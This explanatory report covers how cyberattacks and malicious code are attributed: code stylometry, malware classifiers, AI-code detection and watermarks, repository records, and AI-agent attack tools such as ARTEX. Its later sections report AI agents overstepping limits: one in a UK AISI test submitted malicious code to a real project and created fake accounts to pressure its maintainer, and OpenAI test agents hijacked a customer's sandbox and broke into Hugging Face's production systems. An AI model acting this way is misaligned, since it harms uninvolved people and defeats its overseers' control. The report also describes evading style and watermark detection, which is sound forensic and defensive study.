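- **Leaks:** WannaCry spread with an attack tool that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017 and that experts believe came from the NSA. An analyst relying on that part alone might have blamed the United States.
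- **Public code:** The security company RiskSense published its own version of the same tool on 9 May so that testers could check their customers' systems. BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of it.
- **Shared suppliers:** One contractor or programmer may write code for several clients. Some of Chosun Expo's programmers also did ordinary work for paying customers abroad, so a routine they reused could in principle turn up in harmless software.

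Dates can rule out some of these explanations. Code that appeared in a suspect's malware two years before anyone leaked it did not come from the leak. Shared private keys and control of the same servers are harder to explain by a sale of source code. Programs from a shared supplier may keep receiving the same changes for years even though different people run them, so analysts also need evidence about the operators.

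### Automated attribution

Researchers also train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to assign malware to groups. *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach* (Hussain and Petrova, 2026) cites a study by Kida and colleagues whose classifier reached 89% accuracy on 3,594 malicious files from 12 groups. The paper's own classifier uses the attackers' behaviour and the victims' country and industry instead of code, and reached 93%. Such results depend heavily on the number of suspects. In another study the paper reviews, the best model chose from 1,027 possible culprits and placed the right one among its top five only 54% of the time.

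An ordinary classifier, like those that Adamov and Carlsson applied to WhisperGate, must choose one of the groups it was trained on, even if none of them is responsible. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, measured the effect on a public collection of malware from 12 groups. Their best ordinary classifier had a precision of 91%, meaning about nine in ten of its attributions were right. When they removed one group at a time from the training data but left its files in the test, average precision fell to 78%. When they removed the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan, precision fell to 54%, and the classifier assigned many of that group's files to two groups believed to be Russian.

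Their remedy lets the system give no answer. They trained two classifiers for each group, each deciding only whether a file belongs to that group. The system tries the most reliable classifiers first and leaves a file unattributed if none accepts it. When all the groups were known, its strictest form made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier, but also 14% fewer correct ones. On average, it left 88% of files from unseen groups unattributed, but only 53% of the Gorgon Group's.

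A larger test combined two collections covering 72 groups. The researchers trained the system on the 12 groups with the most files, and 87% of the test files came from the other 60. The system rejected 94% of the files from those unseen groups and attributed 70% of the files from known groups. Williams and colleagues report a precision of 92%, which their introduction describes as applying to files from known groups. Precision could be much lower for an analyst who also receives files from unseen groups. At the published rates, 1,000 test files would include 870 from unseen groups, and the system would wrongly accept about 52 of them. It would attribute about 91 of the remaining 130. More than a third of its attributions would therefore be wrong because the files came from groups it had never seen.

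Any mistakes in earlier human attributions also affect the tests. The two collections shared 514 files and agreed on the labels for 99% of them, but both may have taken the labels from the same published reports. The researchers also drew the training and test files for known groups from the same pool, so some test files may be close variants of training files. Such variants are easier to recognise than malware that a group writes a year later.

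## Identifying an author or an AI model from coding style

Comparing code with known malware works only if the attacker reused some of that malware. When a program is entirely new, analysts can still use stylometry, which identifies an author from measurable habits. Scholars had applied it to prose for a century before researchers used it on software. One programmer opens every brace on a new line, while another prefers a certain kind of loop or packs everything into one long function. Few people share hundreds of these habits, even though thousands share any one of them.

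### From a file to a name

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, developed a method that much later research builds on or attacks. They first turn each source file into a list of numbers called features. Layout features record, for example, whether the author indents with tabs or spaces. Lexical features count words, symbols and functions.

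Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares it to the parse tree of a sentence. In the tree for `if (x < 0) return 1;`, the "if" is at the top, with the comparison and the "return" below it. The software counts how often each pair of neighbouring elements occurs. Those counts stay the same if somebody reindents the file or rewrites its comments.

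Many features say nothing about the author, so the researchers score each feature M by its information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the author before looking at the feature, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 250 equally likely authors, H(A) is log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. A habit that half of them always show and the other half never show removes 1 bit, and a habit they all share removes none. Eight unrelated habits of the first kind would therefore almost single out one author. Real programmers are less consistent, and the team kept 928 of about 120,000 features. Of those kept, 44% were syntactic and only 1% concerned layout, which any code formatter can change.

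The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier made up of 300 decision trees, on files by known authors. Each tree is a series of questions about a file's features that leads to one author's name. Every tree is trained on a different random sample, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. For an unknown file, the software picks the most common result, and its confidence score is the share of trees that produced it.

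### Results on known programmers

The files came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so differences between files depend more on the programmer than on the task. The classifier was trained on eight files per person, each about 70 lines long. It identified the author of a ninth file 95% of the time among 250 candidates and about 93% among 1,600. More skilled programmers were easier to identify.

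Victims usually find a compiled program, which no longer has the original layout or comments. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, final version 2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that many coding habits can still be recovered. They disassembled and decompiled each program, built syntax trees from the approximate source code, and in the end needed only 53 features.

| Compiled code | Candidates | Correct attributions |
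|---|---|---|
| Contest programs | 100 | 96% |
| Contest programs | 600 | 83% |
| Contest programs, strongest compiler optimisation | 100 | 89% |
| Contest programs, automatically obfuscated | 100 | 88% |
| Real projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site | 50 | 65% |

The GitHub result is the closest to an investigator's situation, because real projects contain other people's code and the researchers had few samples for some programmers. Even in that test, they assumed that the analyst knew the compiler and settings used to build the program. They did not test programs that were written by several people or encrypted by a packer, and malware is often both.

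The researchers tested the method on 13 programs by four members of Nulled.IO, a hacker forum whose private messages had leaked. The classifier correctly attributed the programs of three members. The fourth had only one program, which the researchers left out of the training data. The classifier's confidence score for that program was low enough to reject the attribution.

General-purpose AI models can now make such comparisons without special training. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), researchers asked several models whether two pieces of code had the same author. GPT-4o was right 87.2% of the time, but a small Llama model mostly answered "not sure" and scored about 5%. Picking one author from many is harder. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) cites 65–69% accuracy for GPT-4 with more than 500 authors and one sample from each.

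### False matches

Like malware classifiers, stylometry has trouble when the culprit is missing from the training data. Caliskan and colleagues trained a classifier on code by 100 programmers, then gave it 900 programs by 100 other people. It assigned every program to someone in the training set.

Analysts can reject matches below a minimum confidence score, but the right minimum varies by task. In a test on source code with 30 candidates, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that a 15% minimum was enough to reject all 420 files by outsiders, meaning programmers who were not among the candidates. In the test on compiled programs with 100 candidates, outsiders' programs scored 40% on average, and the researchers needed a minimum of about 72% to get 90% of all decisions right. An analyst who used the 15% minimum on the compiled programs would probably have accepted false matches for most of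 the outsiders' programs.

Investigators may instead ask whether a particular suspect wrote a file. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested this, their classifier correctly attributed all of the suspect's files, but it also attributed about 18% of other programmers' files to the suspect.

Even a much better test produces many false matches when investigators run it on enough people. Suppose a test catches 99% of true authors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. An investigator runs it on 10,000 programmers, one of whom wrote the malware. The test will almost certainly flag the author, but it will also flag about 1% of the other 9,999, or 100 innocent people. The probability that any one flagged person is the author is

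0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or slightly under 1%. If the author is not among the 10,000, the investigator still gets about 100 names, all of them wrong.

The same test is far more useful on a short list. Suppose other evidence shows that the author must be one of 20 people, all equally likely. The investigator can expect only 0.19 false matches, and a flagged person has about an 84% chance of being the author. Style evidence is therefore better for checking existing suspects than for finding new ones.

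A search of 10,000 people would need a false-match rate of about one in a million to produce only one false match per hundred searches. Tests of the size described here are too small to establish such a low rate. A classifier that made no false matches on 900 files could still have a true false-match rate as high as one in 300.

### Authors who change their style

All these results assume the programmer is not trying to mislead anyone. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers with no training in forgery to make one person's code look like another's. Their first attempts fooled the Caliskan-Islam classifier 61% of the time. The rate rose to 70% after they tested their forgeries against the classifier and revised them.

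The forgeries also fooled human analysts 57% of the time when the analysts did not expect any. Warning the analysts cut this to 24%, but it also made them suspicious of genuine code, which lowered their accuracy on that code from 93% to 76%.

Quiring, Maier and Rieck automated the process in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). Their software altered the style of programs by 204 contestants without changing what the programs did, which reduced the accuracy of two leading attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also imitate a chosen person, and the researchers concluded that current methods were unsuitable for practical use. The software could submit code to the classifier repeatedly and see the scores, which a culprit normally could not do with an investigator's private tool. The 61% result is more worrying because the forgers got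 it before they had any feedback.

### Code written by AI models

Stylometry depends on a style belonging to one person, but an AI model writes code for many people. Investigators may therefore want to know whether a model wrote the code and, if so, which one.

Tools for detecting AI-written prose do poorly on code, so researchers have built separate detectors. Bisztray and colleagues review several. One distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 96% accuracy, while another averaged 84% on code by the StarCoder2 model in ten programming languages. Editing the code can make it much harder to detect. On CodeMirage, a collection covering ten models and ten languages, detection reached an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines the share of AI-written files a detector flags with the share of flagged files that are AI-written, and its maximum is 1. When a different model had paraphrased the code,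 the score fell to 0.65.

To test whether AI models can be told apart by their code, Bisztray and colleagues had eight models each write a C program for each of 4,000 tasks, which were generated from 300 templates such as sorting a list of a given size. They trained classifiers on 80% of the 32,000 programs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier identified which of five models from different developers had written a program 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also reports high accuracy, using structural patterns in JavaScript code.

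These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy in real cases. Each template produced about 13 tasks, so unless the researchers kept whole templates out of the training data, many test programs solved nearly the same task as a training program. The classifier also chooses only among the five models it was trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, is newer than all five, so the classifier would have to attribute its code to an older model.

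Investigators in real cases have relied more on expert judgment than on classifiers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's Python script that exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, because the script was full of tutorial-style comments, had a textbook layout and included an invented severity score. They did not identify the model, though they did not think it was Google's Gemini.

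The invented score is probably the best of these clues, because criminals have little reason to rate the severity of their own secret exploit, whereas many people write tidy, heavily commented Python. The analysts gave no error rate for their judgment. In CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russia-linked intruders used in Ukraine, they also found comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. They think the operator asked a model for filler code to hide the malicious part.

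### Watermarks

An AI developer can make its model's code easier to recognise by adding a statistical watermark to the model's choice of tokens, the small pieces that make up its output. In one well-known scheme, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide all possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In unmarked text about half the tokens are green, and a detector measures the excess:

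z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. If 260 of a file's 400 tokens are green, z is 6. Unmarked text would score this high about one time in a billion, which is rare enough for searching very large collections.

Code is harder to watermark than prose because the next token is often nearly certain. After `for (int i = 0; i < n;` a model will nearly always write `i++`, whatever colour it is. Suppose the model has a real choice at only 100 of the 400 positions and picks green at 65 of them. The other 300 positions contribute about 150 green tokens by chance, so G is 215 and z is only 1.5. About one unmarked file in 15 scores at least that high. Some watermarks for code therefore count only the positions where the model had a real choice, which would raise z to 3 in this example.

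Ordinary editing, such as renaming variables and rewriting passages, weakens the mark further. Because the colour of each token depends on the one before it, changing one token can also change the colour of the next. If edits scramble half of the file that scored 6, the untouched half still has about 130 green tokens and the scrambled half about 100, so the score falls to 3. About one unmarked file in 740 scores at least that high, so a search of 10,000 unmarked files would give about 13 false matches. Compiling the code removes the tokens altogether.

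A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the code. Some models have no watermark, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can use software that doesn't add one. An intact watermark identifies the model or service but not the customer who used it.

### The Russian comments in exploit_agent

Analysts can also use the language of a program's comments as a clue to who wrote it. On 16 November 2026, Google reported on exploit_agent, an attack system its analysts had found on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the system connects several AI agents to language models, some of them running locally. It compares web applications before and after a security patch to work out what the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack with no human involved. The server also held stolen data.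 Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the keys to AI services "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)".

Google did not name a group or a state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google based its attribution to Russian speakers on the comments. The headline goes further than this evidence, because an operator who speaks no Russian could have obtained the tool from a Russian-speaking author. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* is more careful, reporting that a Russian speaker may have developed the tool, operated it, or both. The language does not establish a country either, since many people in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also speak Russian.

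*Nightmare for global giants*, a commentary in Pravda.ru, a Russian outlet with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that the comments prove very little because somebody could have copied them from public code, planted them to mislead investigators, or had an AI model write them. Google's findings support part of this objection. Help Net Security reports that Google also investigated a platform for influence campaigns that prompted models to imitate local dialects and add typos. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, says that convincing false flags used to take considerable expertise, and that AI can help attackers imitate another group's style or language.

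A comment that contains the project's own name is unlikely to have been copied from unrelated public code, although the operator may have taken over the whole system from somebody else. The comments could also have been written by a model. According to Otto, the configuration file contained an instruction to enter the keys there rather than in a chat, which sounds like a note from an AI coding assistant. Assistants usually reply in the language of the request, so the comment would suggest that whoever set up the system wrote to the assistant in Russian. Someone could also have planted the Russian comments, which is harder to rule out because it would take only one extra sentence in a prompt. Investigators could compare the comments with the operator's saved prompts and command history, if the server kept any, because keeping up a false language through weeks of routine work is much harder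 than faking a few comments.

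## Tracing code through its development records

Besides the clues they leave by accident in coding style and stray comments, programmers deliberately record their work. Most software, including many attack tools, is developed in a repository, which keeps every saved version of the code and records who changed what and when. If malicious code entered a program through its repository, investigators can often find the exact change and the account that made it, but finding the person who controlled the account is much harder.

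### What a repository records

Most projects use Git, a program that saves changes in units called commits. A commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, a message and the identifier of the commit before it. It also records a name, email address and time for the author, who wrote the change, and for the committer, who added it to the project. The commit's own identifier is a hash of all this, so commits form a hash chain, like the entries in a tamper-evident log. Anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can therefore detect a change to an old commit.

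A commit can still contain false details when it is created, because Git takes names, email addresses and times from the programmer's own computer, where anybody can set them to anything. Hosting services such as GitHub keep separate records that the programmer does not write, including which account uploaded the commits, when the server received them and from which internet address. They also store each account's creation date, its comments, and the reviews in which other developers approved or rejected a change. The public can see only some of these records, and investigators usually need a court order to get the internet addresses used to log in.

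Investigators normally start from the malicious lines. Git can list the commit that last changed each line, and that commit leads to its author, uploader and reviewers. Investigators then compare the published program with the repository, because an attacker may have altered only the published copy. Finally, they check when the account that submitted the code first appeared, which other projects it contributed to, who vouched for it and at what hours it was active.

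Development records can point to an innocent person. In March 2026, someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to plant malware in Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* lists a North Korean group, Stardust Chollima, as the likely culprit. Records can also mislead when an AI assistant writes the code. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes weaknesses in a coding assistant that reads text from strangers while it works on a repository. If such text can steer the assistant, the commit will appear under the assistant's name even though a stranger directed the change.

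### Signatures, attestations and reproducible builds

A developer can sign a commit with a private key, a secret number whose public counterpart anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this content, including the identifier of the previous commit, but not who that person was. The time in the commit is whatever the signer's computer supplied. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last ten minutes. It issues a certificate to whoever logs in to a given account and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The log establishes when the signature was made, but the investigator must still find out who logged in.

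Criminals can also buy signatures for finished programs. AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog summarising Microsoft's findings, describes a service called Fox Tempest that charged $5,000 to $7,500 per signing and had four criminal groups among its customers. Programs from all four groups could therefore carry signatures from the same supplier.

The next record covers the build, the process that turns source code into the program people install. An attestation is a signed statement about one step of that process. With in-toto, a framework that researchers at New York University began, a project's owner signs a list of the steps and the keys authorized for each. Whoever performs a step then signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A checker can confirm that an authorized key signed every step and that nobody swapped a file between steps.

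SLSA, a standard that began at Google, grades how far others can trust such statements. Its first build level requires only that a statement of how the program was built exists, and its writer could have made it up. The second requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the statement. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the project's own build scripts, so that even a dishonest maintainer cannot easily forge a statement.

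Reproducible builds remove the need to trust the builder. Developers take out everything that varies between builds, such as embedded times and the order of files, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If several people do this and the hashes of their programs match, the program almost certainly came from that source. But the source may be malicious, and if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised program.

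Suppose a backdoored program comes with all of these records. An investigator could establish that it came from a particular commit, that a particular service built it at 14:10, and that the commit was signed with the key registered to a particular account. This evidence is strong, but it concerns only files, machines, keys and accounts. To identify a person, the investigator needs other kinds of evidence, such as login addresses, payments, a seized laptop or a witness.

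### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, disclosed a backdoor in the two newest releases of XZ Utils. He had been investigating why remote logins on a test machine took half a second too long. The backdoor would have let an attacker run commands on certain systems through the remote login service without a password.

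The releases came from an account called Jia Tan, whose history was public. It appeared on GitHub in 2021 and sent its first change to XZ that October. At the time, the project depended on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. In the spring of 2022 two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about his slow progress and pressed him to share control. Researchers later found almost no other trace of either and suspect that both were invented. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes without Collin's approval, and that March the account published its first release.

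The backdoor followed in two parts in February 2024. Jia Tan put the harmful code into the repository disguised as damaged files for testing the compression. The script that unpacked this code and built it into the program was only in the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributors download, so somebody who read the repository alone would have missed it.

The protections described above would have had mixed results, and none would have revealed who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan's signatures on the release archives were valid, and rebuilding the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Requiring a hosted service to build the archive from the repository would have been more useful, because the extra script could not have got in unnoticed. Comparing the archive with the repository could also have exposed the script, but projects that use this build system routinely ship extra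 generated files, so a difference was not suspicious in itself.

In the days after the disclosure, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger analysed the times of Jia Tan's commits. About 440 were recorded in a time zone eight hours ahead of universal time, which fits China. Nine were recorded two or three hours ahead, depending on the season, as in much of eastern Europe. In one case the zone changed between commits too close together for anyone to have flown between the two regions. The account's hours also look more like a working day in eastern Europe, and it was active on Chinese holidays but quiet at Christmas and New Year. Karty and Henniger thought the programmer probably set the clock to a Chinese zone but occasionally forgot to, though someone faking a time zone could also have planted the nine exceptions.

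Some security specialists suspect a state, because few criminals would spend more than two years on one target. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, told *Wired* that the operation fitted APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The seasonal clock change does not fit Moscow well, because Russia no longer changes its clocks. More than two and a half years later, no government or company is known to have publicly identified the person or team behind the account.

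### Fake accounts in an AI test

In July 2026 an AI agent targeted a real software project in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute, which published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that October, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

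The project's records could have led an investigator to the accounts. The institute was running the agent in its own test, so it could also connect the accounts to a run and the run to a model. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The replays help to explain the behaviour, but the evidence linking this model to these accounts comes from the original test. If an anonymous customer had been running the agent, the maintainer would have had several accounts and no obvious way to learn that one program controlled them all.

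The case also casts doubt on a common safeguard, the requirement that a second developer approve each change. Many projects have this rule, as does the highest of SLSA's levels for source code. But a recorded approval shows only that it came from a second account, and one person or agent can control both accounts.

### ARTEX and its users

Investigators know the history of the XZ Utils code but not its author. ARTEX presents the opposite problem. It is a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator types in a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps using whichever outside language model the operator has connected. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), The Record identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

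Li, the developer, withdrew the repository on 8 October after reports of attacks. According to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, Li issued a statement that day condemning the misuse, denying involvement in the attacks and ending public updates. The Record reported that Li also denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. Investigators can test the denial of involvement against evidence about each attack, but server logs cannot settle whether someone who publishes such a tool shares the blame for its misuse, which is a legal and moral question.

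ARTEX's ownership is more complicated than its authorship. The Chinese security company ThreatBook said on 16 October that the tool had begun as a personal project of its RedAgents product lead. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ThreatBook claimed ownership in November and started selling a version called ARTEX Pro, and Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

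By the time Li withdrew the code, other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, or copies under their own accounts, according to figures from the security company Datadog cited by Freedom Bunker (2026). Researchers at another company, Infrawatch, later counted over 130 variants. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that a scan by the company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves some 815 that look separate. The scan counted installations, and one operator may have several.

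Between early October and late November, three companies and the FBI reported on who was using it.

| Report | Group named | Main evidence for the link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 7 October | None; a Chinese speaker after money | Chinese prompts and use of ARTEX | Moderate |
| Microsoft, 21 October | Storm-0940, "China-state aligned" | Servers and other indicators it ties to the group | "Assesses"; no level reported |
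| CrowdStrike, 29 October | Vapor Panda, linked to China | An ARTEX controller tied to the group's servers | No level reported |
| Amazon, 13 November | Several unnamed groups linked to China | Language, time zone, targets and tools in captured agent records | Moderate |
| FBI, 13 November | None | Eleven earlier reports | None given |
| Microsoft, 25 November | Six groups, Chinese, North Korean and criminal | Its own observation of their campaigns | "Has observed"; no level reported |

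CrowdStrike's first report, on attacks against South Korean banks, came closest to identifying a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) explains how. All the attacks led to one internet address, which hosted an ARTEX installation and an open folder. A file in the folder contained a second address, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and gave an age, a messaging account and a city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details were likely the attacker's own. A man who answered a call to a phone number in the report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

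CrowdStrike expressed moderate confidence only about the attacker's language and motive. One of its two stated reasons for its conclusion about language was that ARTEX is Chinese-developed. That is stronger evidence about Li than about the attacker, though a tool with Chinese roots probably did spread first among Chinese speakers. The Chinese prompts are better evidence of the attacker's language because they were on the attacker's own servers.

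Microsoft attributes the October compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which companies use to copy their Microsoft 365 data, to Storm-0940. The attackers used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications to try to enter more than 2,250 customer systems. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the sign-ins came from one range of addresses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) adds that shared indicators connected this activity with an earlier, wholly unsuccessful wave of password guessing, which Microsoft also attributes to Storm-0940. ConnectWise agreed that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared responsible, but the two statements are not independent because ConnectWise relied partly on intelligence from Microsoft,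 as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) notes.

The Vapor Panda campaign was separate, according to CrowdStrike. One ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked the controller to infrastructure the group already used. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) describes recovered transcripts containing orders in Chinese labelled "human instruction", so a person was directing the agents. CrowdStrike's "moderate confidence" in this case concerned how many break-ins had succeeded.

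Amazon's evidence came from decoy servers that imitate popular services for reaching AI models. Agents running on ARTEX sent requests to the decoys, and the requests contained the agents' working records. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* lists Amazon's four reasons for suspecting groups linked to China: prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time, targets that suited Chinese interests, and tools used mostly by such groups. Some instructions also prohibited attacks on targets in mainland China. The language, clock setting and prohibition all suggest somebody living in China, but they fit an ordinary criminal avoiding the local police about as well as a state group. The largest campaign, which was stealing access to AI models, is also consistent with ordinary crime. If the tools Amazon meant included ARTEX, that reason became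 weaker within two weeks, when Microsoft named two North Korean groups among ARTEX's users.

The FBI did not blame any organisation or government, according to Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* (2026), a Vietnamese report. The FBI's alert described "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Microsoft's November list supports that description, as it included both Salt Typhoon, known for spying on American telephone companies, and Storm-3358, which Freedom Bunker describes as a Cambodia-based group that attacks banks for money. US officials have also linked ARTEX to breaches at American agencies, according to the Hindustan Times.

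### What knowing the author adds

Analysts can use ARTEX's published code to learn which traces the tool leaves no matter who runs it. CrowdStrike advises defenders to search for commands that contain "artx" and for a particular folder name. Finding them shows that somebody ran ARTEX, but the same markers could appear in attacks by all six of the groups Microsoft identified. A Chinese-language console doesn't help identify the operator either if the software came that way. After setting these traces aside, analysts are left with the operator's own work, such as added tools, typed instructions, chosen targets and rented servers.

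The development history can also supply dates and branches. An ARTEX attack before July 2026 would have pointed to Li or somebody with early access, but the FBI dates the misuse from August, when anyone could download it. Changes made in a fork can narrow the list of suspects a little. AntiFox began as a copy of ARTEX 0.1.1, and AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют ИИ-агентов AntiFox для кражи учетных данных AWS* connects it with attacks on Amazon cloud accounts. But AntiFox is also public, so anyone could have used it.

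GitHub may be able to identify the accounts that made the 12,000 forks, but the operator may not be among them, because anyone can download public code without an account. Even if the operator were among them, a clue that ruled out 99% of the accounts would leave 120. A seller's customer list would be shorter, so if an attack could only have come from ARTEX Pro, investigators could ask its seller who bought it.

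Evidence from the operator's own machines can support stronger conclusions than code alone. In July 2026 the security company Group-IB described a set of intrusions it calls JadeProx, which used a custom program for loading malware. Another company, Sophos, had found the same encryption key in several copies of the program but declined to conclude that one actor was behind them. Group-IB could tie the copies to particular intrusions in Asia because it had the contents of a server the attackers had left open, including their command history. It still did not name an established group, because tools circulate freely among hackers linked to China, according to The Hacker News' *China-Nexus JadeProx Uses New TriBack Loader in Government and Healthcare Attacks* (2026).

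How much the author's identity helps investigators find the attacker therefore depends on who else could use the code. Anybody could run ARTEX, so knowing that Li wrote it does little to show who attacked the South Korean banks. The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with one private key. It could have been installed on thousands of computers, but only its makers, or someone they gave the key to, could have used it. If investigators ever identify Jia Tan, they will probably also have found the operator or someone who knows who it was.

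## Matching a victim's logs with an AI developer's records

When an AI agent breaks into a company, the evidence is usually in two places. The victim's logs cover the actions that reached its systems, and the AI developer's records cover the run in which the agent chose those actions. Neither side may know that the other has the rest of the evidence. Nine days after the break-in, and partly by luck, Hugging Face and OpenAI realised that they were investigating the same event.

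### From the break-in to the admission

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems (the live systems its users rely on) on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The rest of the sequence comes from the two companies' own accounts.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects the intruders and shuts them out | Keeps running its ExploitGym hacking test |
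| 16 July | Discloses an attack by an AI agent running on an unknown model | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | Receives an internal alert at 12:03 universal time, traces it to ExploitGym and starts stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found, and reports two further matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and concludes that its agents were probably involved |
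| 21 July | | Says so publicly |

The alert of 19 July came from the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, not from their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the later attack was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect the agents, since Hugging Face's disclosure had prompted only a customer's question.

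Even the companies' dates need checking. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts the first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's later written report does. OpenAI's stated confidence also rose within a day. It describes its 20 July conclusion as "likely", but its public statement on 21 July, which Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes, said "we now know".

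### What Hugging Face could learn alone

Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI had come forward by the time the timeline was published and contributed to it (Fortune, 2026), so the earlier disclosure better shows what a victim can find out on its own.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it already knew how the intruders had got in, which credentials they had accessed and how far they had spread, and it could tell real damage from decoy activity. The speed and volume of the commands, and the many short-lived sandboxes they came from, pointed to an autonomous agent system. The company could not name the model, but thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

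Much of this came from logs that the agents left in a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over the sandbox and launched the attack from it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it retrieved some of these logs while fighting off the intrusion. Hugging Face matched the commands in them with its own server logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

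noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of actions per day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. Another 4,914, or 28% of the total, came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered production, and most of those would have left little or no trace on Hugging Face's servers. Without the sandbox's log, the attack would have seemed to the company to begin two days later than it did. The attack's internet address would have led only to Modal and to the customer, who was another victim.

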